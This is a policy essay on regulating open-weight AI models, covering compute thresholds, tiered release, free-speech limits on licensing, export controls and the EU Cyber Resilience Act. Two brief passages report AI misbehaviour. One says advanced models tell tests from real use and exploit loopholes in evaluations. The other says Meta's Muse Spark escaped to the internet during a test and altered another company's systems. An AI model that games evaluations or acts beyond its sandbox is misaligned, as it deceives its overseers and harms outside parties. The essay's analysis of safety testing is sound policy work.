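None of the state laws sets a level of danger at which release becomes illegal. A large developer must follow its framework, but it writes that framework and chooses the thresholds itself. If the framework allowed the release of a very dangerous model, the developer could publish the weights as long as it reported its assessments honestly. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as large.

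### Duties before and after publication

An open developer can do almost everything these laws require before release, including notifying the authorities, publishing a framework, testing the model and paying an auditor. Its tests need to be more demanding than a closed developer's, because people will modify the model and ordinary testing with prompts shows only the least that a determined attacker could achieve. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating these modifications through malicious fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights and changes to the model's internal activity.

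After release, the developer of an open model cannot monitor or withdraw copies that run elsewhere. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes for monitoring, such as studying abuse of comparable closed models and tracking modified versions on hosting platforms. These may reveal new kinds of misuse, but not what a particular person is doing at home.

Reporting duties still formally apply, but a developer could comply fully without ever telling the authorities anything new. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model may learn of the incident from the news.

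Protecting weights from theft makes sense only while they are secret, so SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased model weights", and Illinois uses the same words. A company may therefore have to protect weights from criminals one day and be allowed to publish them for anyone to download the next. The duty is still useful because it gives the developer time to finish testing and decide against release. But if theft would be dangerous because unknown people would obtain the weights, publication has the same result on a much larger scale, and the state laws require little more than documents beforehand.

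### Tiered release

Two proposals would link the test results to the form of release. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open more capable models only when there is credible evidence that the developers can manage the risks, rather than treat release as a simple choice between open and closed. Their main complaint is that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. They note that Meta released the open-weight Llama 4 family without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

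Tse and colleagues apply the idea by defining three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after likely modifications, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or delays access, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or offering an API while it considers whether to publish. In the red zone, it suspends release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, only wider defences remain, such as DNA screening or software repairs.

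They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. A closed developer's controls reduce the risk somewhat, while an open release reaches everyone from casual users to well-equipped teams. Casual users need little skill, because a team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for them. The lower threshold follows directly from the argument that release is irreversible, yet all four laws set the same threshold for open and closed models.

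The zones would be hard to put in a statute. Tse and colleagues place a model by a "holistic judgment" of its capabilities, its possible users, where they will run it and how well society could cope with misuse. A model might be red this year and green after software companies fix the flaws it could exploit. That is sensible as risk management, but a developer facing a fine needs to know in advance which zone its model is in. Developers also classify their own models, and the companies most eager to publish may be the most optimistic. An outside evaluator with full access to the weights would help.

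### What a count of operations misses

A compute line can miss strong models and catch weak ones. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula, applied to the parameters in use, gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute that the EU AI Act sets as its threshold, and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 matched or beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, yet the Act presumes systemic risk for the Llama model but not for V3. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and Özcan and colleagues report that a 2025 update brought R1 close to the best closed models. The Commission could have designated R1 as a model with systemic risk, but the compute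 presumption would not have covered it.

JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that distillation adds to the problem. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from April 2025, uses 17 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained it partly by distillation from Behemoth, an unreleased model that uses 288 billion parameters per token. Behemoth's own training would have passed the European threshold after about 6 trillion tokens, but Maverick's total doesn't include that compute.

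A developer may even distil a competitor's model without permission. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* describes one such accusation by Michael Kratsios, a White House official, who alleged that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, had used a platform designed to evade detection. If an allegation of this kind is true, the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher, so even a law that counted that compute would be difficult to apply.

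Capability can also come from outside the training run. The Carnegie Endowment notes that powerful systems increasingly combine several models with other software and gain ability from the computing power used to run them. A user who lets a model work on a problem for a day may get a result that the same weights could not produce in a minute.

A fixed compute threshold suits open models particularly badly because they usually arrive later than closed ones. Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability is closed and takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train, and better methods halve the compute needed for that ability every year. A year later, an open developer could match it with 7.5 × 10^25 operations. The closed developer would have had to comply with SB 53, but the open developer would not, although its release may be riskier.

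The compute threshold will also cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models will be ordinary for their time. The legislature could raise the threshold to exempt them, but if the danger depends on an absolute level of ability, such as being able to help with a virus, a higher threshold would exempt dangerous models.

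California plans to revisit its compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out the department's duty to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training whether the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favour compute thresholds over capability tests.

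### What testing misses

A high score on a dangerous task is strong evidence that a model has the ability, but a low score may mean only that the testers gave up too soon. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any model that scores above 50 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model scores 40 percent with simple prompts, but 60 percent after a week of fine-tuning and with access to a search engine. Whether it can be released depends on whether anyone does that extra work, and a developer that wants to release it has little reason to.

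Even honest testers cannot try every modification that thousands of people will make over several years. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. They cite research showing that this gap grows with model size. They also warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring result may not predict how the model behaves later.

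OpenAI's release of gpt-oss is the best-known example of worst-case testing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI concluded the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones, but objects that the company judged this by its own framework without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Voluntary testing therefore disadvantages careful companies and does little to reduce the total risk, which is a good reason to make it compulsory.

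The two measures work best in sequence. A compute threshold can identify early which developers must test, and the test results can then inform the decision to publish. The threshold should be low enough to include efficient and distilled models, since a harmless model that is included only has to go through a round of testing. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP for open releases would have included V3 and Maverick. It would also have included the 70-billion-parameter model in the hiring example, whose developer might reasonably object to paying for the tests.

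### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models affects how much time a release rule can provide. Özcan and colleagues report that in 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. More recent estimates are shorter. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put it at about six months. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the International Center for Law & Economics suggested measuring the gap in "quarters rather than years". K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and scored near the top of industry benchmarks, according to Just Security.

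Six months is one blogger's estimate, and benchmarks may overstate the abilities of a model whose developer concentrated on them. But the sources agree on the rough size of the gap between closed and open models, so dangerous abilities are unlikely to remain available only through an API for many years after they first appear.

Astral Codex Ten finds this somewhat reassuring, because six months would let the makers of closed models warn the public and prepare defences. That works for a software flaw that a company can repair in a week, but much less well for replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations or developing a vaccine. The six months also help only if somebody tests the closed model for the relevant danger as soon as it exists, which is a reason to apply capability rules to closed models even if the main concern is open release.

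### Enforcing a ban on release

The US government has considered restricting open weights before. In July 2024 NTIA recommended against restrictions for the time being, and advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed thresholds and be ready to act. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The department's reason, quoted by Gomes, was that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The department began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025.

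No binding federal threshold for release has replaced it. The federal review of August 2026 is voluntary, and *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) notes that it apparently excludes open models. *The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill from July published by the Office of Representative Trahan, would define frontier models by the same 10^26 threshold that the states use.

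Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. A ban on publishing *new* models above a set capability would be easier to enforce than most rules on use. The authorities would notice a violation because publication is public. Few organisations can afford to train such a model, and those based in the United States have addresses, assets and employees whom the threat of prison would deter. The authorities could therefore mostly detect violations, trace them and act against those responsible, which they cannot do when a person uses a model at home.

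Capability thresholds would bind only developers within a government's jurisdiction. An American ban would not stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, and one foreign release could supply attackers anywhere. MacCarthy suggests that hosting platforms and cloud providers could enforce a ban. That would keep a forbidden foreign model away from most American businesses, which rely on those services. But it would do little against a group that downloads the model through BitTorrent and runs it on its own hardware, and the ban is meant to prevent catastrophic harm by such groups.

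Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips used to train a model are the obvious example. Restricting these chips might delay a foreign release, though better training methods would weaken the restrictions just as they weaken a compute threshold.

A release ban is therefore fully effective only if at least the United States and China adopt it. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that both governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models. The United States wanted to protect investment in its own companies' models, but China was considering limits on technology exports. Neither aim commits a government to holding back a dangerous model that it would like others to use. A ban by one country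 alone would still cause some delay whenever that country's developers would otherwise have published first.

### What free-speech law would require of a licence

Congress could require developers to obtain a licence before publishing a model above the threshold, instead of banning release. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that prevent people from speaking until an official permits it. They might treat a licence requirement for weights as a prior restraint, depending on whether weights are speech under the First Amendment.

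The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both his paper and his source code. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a district court held that both were speech and that the export restriction was unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, objecting that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government loosened its rules.

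The same Lawfare article argues that model weights have no general protection as speech. The court in Bernstein's case stressed that people can read source code. Nobody can read a model's 70 billion weights to learn what their author thinks. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech because of how developers make them and what they contain. If they are pure speech, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means.

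The first view seems stronger for most publishers, who release weights for people to run rather than to express an idea. But a researcher who publishes a model to demonstrate a finding has a better claim to be expressing one, and a licensing rule would probably apply to both.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled but concludes that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections. Case law indicates what these might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed period, to go to court to block a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. The reviewing court had to rule promptly. In other cases, the Supreme Court has required licensing officials to follow narrow, definite standards.

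For AI models, Congress might specify the tests and threshold scores, and give the regulator 45 days to examine a model. If the regulator had not gone to court by then, the developer could publish. These safeguards would prevent officials from delaying a release indefinitely or blocking a company they disliked. But 45 days may be too short to test thoroughly what people could do by modifying the weights. The burden of proof is a deeper problem, because supporters of capability rules want developers to show that a model is safe enough before an irreversible release, whereas *Freedman* would require the government to show that the model is dangerous.

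A capability threshold follows danger more closely than a compute threshold, but it may be harder to defend in court. A compute threshold does not depend on what a model can write, so a court would probably call it content-neutral and review it more leniently. A test of whether the model can explain how to make a weapon looks more like regulation of content, although the government could reply that it is regulating a function.

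If strict scrutiny applied, preventing a pandemic would clearly be a compelling interest. The government would still have to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as DNA screening, would not be enough. It could answer that screening can fail and does nothing against cyberattacks, but it would need evidence about the particular model.

Disclosure laws do not avoid these problems entirely, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state AI disclosure laws may violate the amendment and describes California as an early test case. A requirement to report a model's release date and supported languages is probably safe, since courts are more tolerant of compulsory statements of plain commercial fact. A developer has a better argument against having to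 publish its assessment of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe, because that assessment is partly opinion.

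## Exemptions that turn on publication or free supply

The state laws on frontier models apply to open and closed developers alike. The White House presented its own review of powerful models to companies on 4 August 2026. According to press reports, however, that review covers closed models but not open-weight ones, whatever people use them for. Export controls and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act contain similar exemptions, which depend on whether someone has published a technology or supplies it outside a business.

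### The federal review of August 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for testing the most advanced models. A developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials assess the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials finished a detailed framework for these reviews by 1 August.

The order is public, but the White House decided not to release the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classifies the cyber benchmarks and the capability threshold, and lets officials share the threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not classify the framework itself.

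Outsiders therefore know about the exemption only from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Axios also reports a provision that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report that three unnamed people confirmed the exclusion. The newsrooms may have spoken to some of the same people, but their accounts agree, so the exemption almost certainly existed in August, though its exact wording is less certain.

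Foreign models fall outside the review whether they are open or closed. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the review applies only to closed American models. It depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, so it has little influence over a developer in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the review was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. In August the administration was still deciding separately how to handle those models.

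The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were already considering adding open models to the framework. A week later, WIRED reported that the change was almost certain. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of WIRED's report, says a White House official expected it within months. Open models would come under the framework once they matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

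The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked for its release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they argued secrecy favoured the largest companies, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. In October the government set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) adds in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that this arrangement may let the industry regulate itself.

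It is unclear whether any of this had changed how open models were treated by December 2026. If officials did what they told WIRED, publication no longer matters, and an open model avoids the review only if it is less capable than the best closed models.

### The campaign for open weights

The exemption followed a dispute about Chinese models. In July 2026, after Moonshot was accused of distilling an American model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. Officials had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another option was the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence.

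Nvidia answered with an open letter, which Microsoft, Meta and eventually more than 250 organisations signed. The letter argued that open weights create competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application builders, and that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked into one supplier. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because businesses that run their own models need chips. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, notes that OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within days.

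Anthropic did not sign. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that instead of a ban, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, replied that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He sees distillation as learning from another model's answers, and considers it no more a theft than training on copyrighted books. He adds that Anthropic is in a poor position to complain, since it paid a large settlement over a library of pirated books. He also argues that restrictions would lead developers around the world to build on Chinese models.

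The criticism is somewhat persuasive when applied to the first two of Anthropic's measures, because limits on chips and distillation would mainly slow down Anthropic's competitors, many of which publish their weights. It is much less persuasive when applied to testing, because Anthropic's own models would have to pass the same tests.

The letter had asked for targeted measures against genuine risks. A test that applies only to the few most capable models is about as targeted as a measure can be. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign "overshot its mark". The campaign set out to stop restrictions on Chinese models and helped win American models an exemption from testing.

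### Two versions of Muse Spark

MacCarthy's main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1 is closed, and Meta began selling access to it through an API on 9 July 2026. On 5 August Meta disclosed that the testing company Irregular had set up a cybersecurity test wrongly, which let the model onto the internet, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing version 1.2 from the tests that version 1.1 would face.

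The example is slightly imperfect because Version 1.1 went on sale before the framework existed, and Ramkumar's sources thought Meta's models might not be advanced enough for the review anyway. But the objection does not depend on Meta. If two models have the same dangerous ability, the open one needs the test more, because its developer cannot withdraw it when something goes wrong.

The test is also practical for models that will be released openly. Before publication, the developer can give officials 30 days' access and meet the framework's reported security conditions, which include limiting its own employees' access and logging who uses the model. The clause that protects open models after release could stay in place, since it would not prevent a test beforehand.

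People often argue that testing an open model is pointless because users will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them, and that nobody treats this as a reason to leave the safeguards out. That answer underrates the difference between open and closed models, since the developer of a closed model can at least cut off the customer.

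The federal review measures how capable a model is at cyberattacks, and removing safeguards does not reduce that capability. Open models with weak safeguards should therefore still be tested, but in a different way. Testers can switch the safeguards off and measure the capability that remains, which is also what the public will get.

### The case for the exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in a 2026 Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*. He argues that once a developer publishes a model, users will fine-tune it, connect it to other software and make thousands of variants. A federal test of the original could be out of date within days, yet still give the model a "misleading government-approved glow". Compulsory testing, he says, would also push the government towards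 licensing, which Trump's order rejects, and would favour companies large enough to afford months of legal work.

The argument that tests become outdated applies only to reassuring results, which may no longer hold if someone later improves the model. A model that can already break into a power company's network will still be able to after publication, so an alarming result remains valid. Officials need alarming results most, and need them before the model is released.

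Cost is a weaker objection to this review than the risk that it will lead to licensing. The review covers only state-of-the-art models, which small research groups cannot afford to train, and lasts at most 30 days. But MacCarthy, who wants more testing, calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because the government can threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. A developer of open models might reasonably fear that a voluntary test would soon become a licensing requirement.

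Oktenli wants developers of open models to publish repeatable evaluations, and wants testing to concentrate on finished systems with access to networks and credentials. That suits a company's AI agent, whose operator can be required to test it, but does not help with an agent that an attacker assembles at home. The article ends with the principle that "Capability should trigger scrutiny", which is hard to reconcile with exempting a highly capable model because its developer intends to give it away.

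The exemption could harm the developers it is meant to help. According to 凤凰网科技, some officials worried that businesses would avoid open models, even cheaper ones, if only closed models could get official approval. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) makes a related point about banks and payment firms, which like to control their own models but must choose suppliers carefully. A bank's risk committee may well prefer a model that the government has examined.

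### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

The leading American AI companies want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would protect cooperation that might otherwise count as collusion. They say they need it to work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that any company using this protection should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after it has passed an independent risk evaluation.

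The schedule matters because American open releases are now voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them and often choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Once weights are public, many cloud companies can offer the same model, and competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing.

This is a better design than the federal exemption, because a company would gain nothing from publishing a model that had not passed. It would also address Masnick's complaint that distillation rules protect the leading companies, since those companies would have to give something in return.

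The bargain would be hard to police, though. Rivals legally allowed to discuss threats to their models could also discuss prices. A company that preferred to keep its models closed could submit ones it expected to fail, and would need to lose the protection if it kept doing so. The evaluators would also feel some pressure to pass a model if the whole schedule depended on it.

### Export controls and published technology

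Publication has a much older role in export law. The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that is "published", which includes anything posted on a public website with no limits on redistribution. The rule makes sense for a journal article, because a government cannot keep foreigners from reading what is already in libraries.

The exemption for published material has an odd effect on AI models. Suppose the government controlled the export of an advanced model's weights. The developer would need a licence to send them to one laboratory in Shanghai, but if it posted them online for anyone to download, including that laboratory, they would count as published and the control would no longer apply. The January 2025 rule on model weights, now abandoned, contained the same kind of exemption.

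Closed models can receive far stricter treatment. Khawam describes a directive of 12 June 2026 in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. The department could impose this requirement because Anthropic still controlled access. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off, and the exclusion for published technology would probably have taken them outside the regulations.

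The exclusion has exceptions, such as files that are ready to produce a gun on a 3D printer, which remain under control even when someone posts them online. The government could write a similar exception for weights above a certain level of danger, although it would face the same First Amendment objections as any licence to publish. According to an article on Just Security, complying with export controls would require a developer to check who was downloading its model, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States.

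On 16 October 2026, China's government published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export would need permission. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese developer would therefore seem to need a simplified licence before publishing a new model on the list, whereas a developer in the United States can remove the control by publishing.

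If export controls work only at chokepoints, as Khawam argues, they have to apply to something a government can still withhold, such as chips or unreleased weights, not a file already copied to thousands of hard drives. Stricter controls on American releases alone could also steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models, which Just Security warns would happen if the United States shut down open development.

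### Free supply and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Manufacturers must design their products securely, fix vulnerabilities for a set period, and report those that attackers are exploiting. Slater explains that the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and creates lighter rules for "open-source software stewards".

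A steward is an organisation, typically a non-profit foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but does not sell it. It must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain problems, but it does not face the Act's fines. The legislature wanted somebody to look after software that thousands of companies depend on, without treating foundations like manufacturers.

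The trigger gives quite different results from the AI Act's rules on use, as some variations on the hiring example show.

| What someone does | High-risk duties under the AI Act | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells a tool for ranking job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteers publish a similar tool for free | Probably not | No |
| An employer builds its own ranking tool from open-source parts | Yes | No |
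| A company sells a program for sorting holiday photographs | No | Yes |

A rule that applies only to commercial supply can miss risks to the people a tool is used on. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the employer's tool because nobody supplied it to anyone, but applicants face the same risks of discrimination and CV theft as they would if the employer had bought it. A use-based rule can instead miss security risks in products with harmless uses, such as the photograph program, which only sorts pictures but could have a security hole that lets an attacker into the user's computer.

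Commercial supply is a reasonable trigger for security duties, because a company with sales can pay people to repair its software and a volunteer often cannot. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a free model can help a criminal just as much as a paid one and often reaches more people.

"Free" is also hard to define when a company supplies the model. A developer might publish its weights without charge to win customers for its cloud service. This can count as commercial under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the answer depends on whether the supplier uses the software to make money from other services. The Product Liability Directive has a similar exclusion and the same difficulty. The Cyber Resilience Act also defines software as computer code, which may not cover a weights file containing 70 billion numbers, although it clearly covers the program that runs the model.

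### How an exemption changes what companies release

Companies may become more open if openness brings a legal advantage. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study this effect. The game is between a developer, who creates a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who fine-tunes it for a particular field.

Openness is a number from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). A regulator sets a threshold, θ, and any model below it incurs a regulatory cost, p. The developer and the specialist bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

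The model assumes that revenue equals the final performance of the product. Opening a model costs the developer money for documentation and release, and loses it some revenue, but it also saves running costs and improves its reputation. Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist. The developer will keep the model closed and pay the cost if

p < θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

where δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a fully closed model, α₀ and α₁ are performance before and after fine-tuning, ε is the benefit to its reputation and c is the cost of running the model.

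Suppose, for simplicity, that fine-tuning adds nothing, so that α₀ and α₁ are both 1, and fix the other values at δ = 0.8, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01. With a low threshold of 0.2, the developer opens the model only if the regulatory cost reaches

0.2 × (0.8 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) × 1 ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of all the revenue from the product. Doubling the threshold to 0.4 doubles that figure. Above a threshold of about 0.48, opening the model enough to qualify would lose the developer money, so no cost, however high, would persuade it. A very high cost would only make it withdraw the model.

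If a model performs five times as well, the cost needed to change its developer's decision is five times as large. Qiu and colleagues accordingly find that companies tend to keep their best models closed and open weaker ones. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the specialist, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. For strong models, a rule that gets the developer to open the model mostly transfers money from the developer to the specialist. A rule that doesn't change the developer's decision only wastes money, because the developer pays and still keeps the model closed.

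By this reasoning, the federal exemption probably has little effect on the release of the most profitable models. If a company sells a model for a year and a review costs it one month's revenue, it loses about 8 percent of the year's revenue, far less than the third in the example. The exemption would matter more to a developer who was already close to publishing.

An exemption can also affect how much a company publishes. A developer who opens a model just to qualify will usually publish only what the exemption requires, since releasing more costs more and brings no extra legal advantage. The AI Act's exemption requires weights, architecture and information on use, so a developer seeking it has no legal reason to release the training data.

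These results depend on strong simplifications. Real openness has several dimensions, and a company may publish weights but withhold code. The model has no rival developers, although competition is one of the main reasons companies publish weights. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that they generally treat more openness and better performance as good, and leave out safety risks.

The model assumes that regulation burdens every closed developer equally. In the federal review, however, a test burdens a developer much more if it expects a bad result, because the government may then press it to delay the release or change its AI model. Such a developer gains the most from an exemption for open weights. The AI Act withdraws its open-source exemption from models with systemic risk, so their developers cannot avoid evaluation by publishing the weights.
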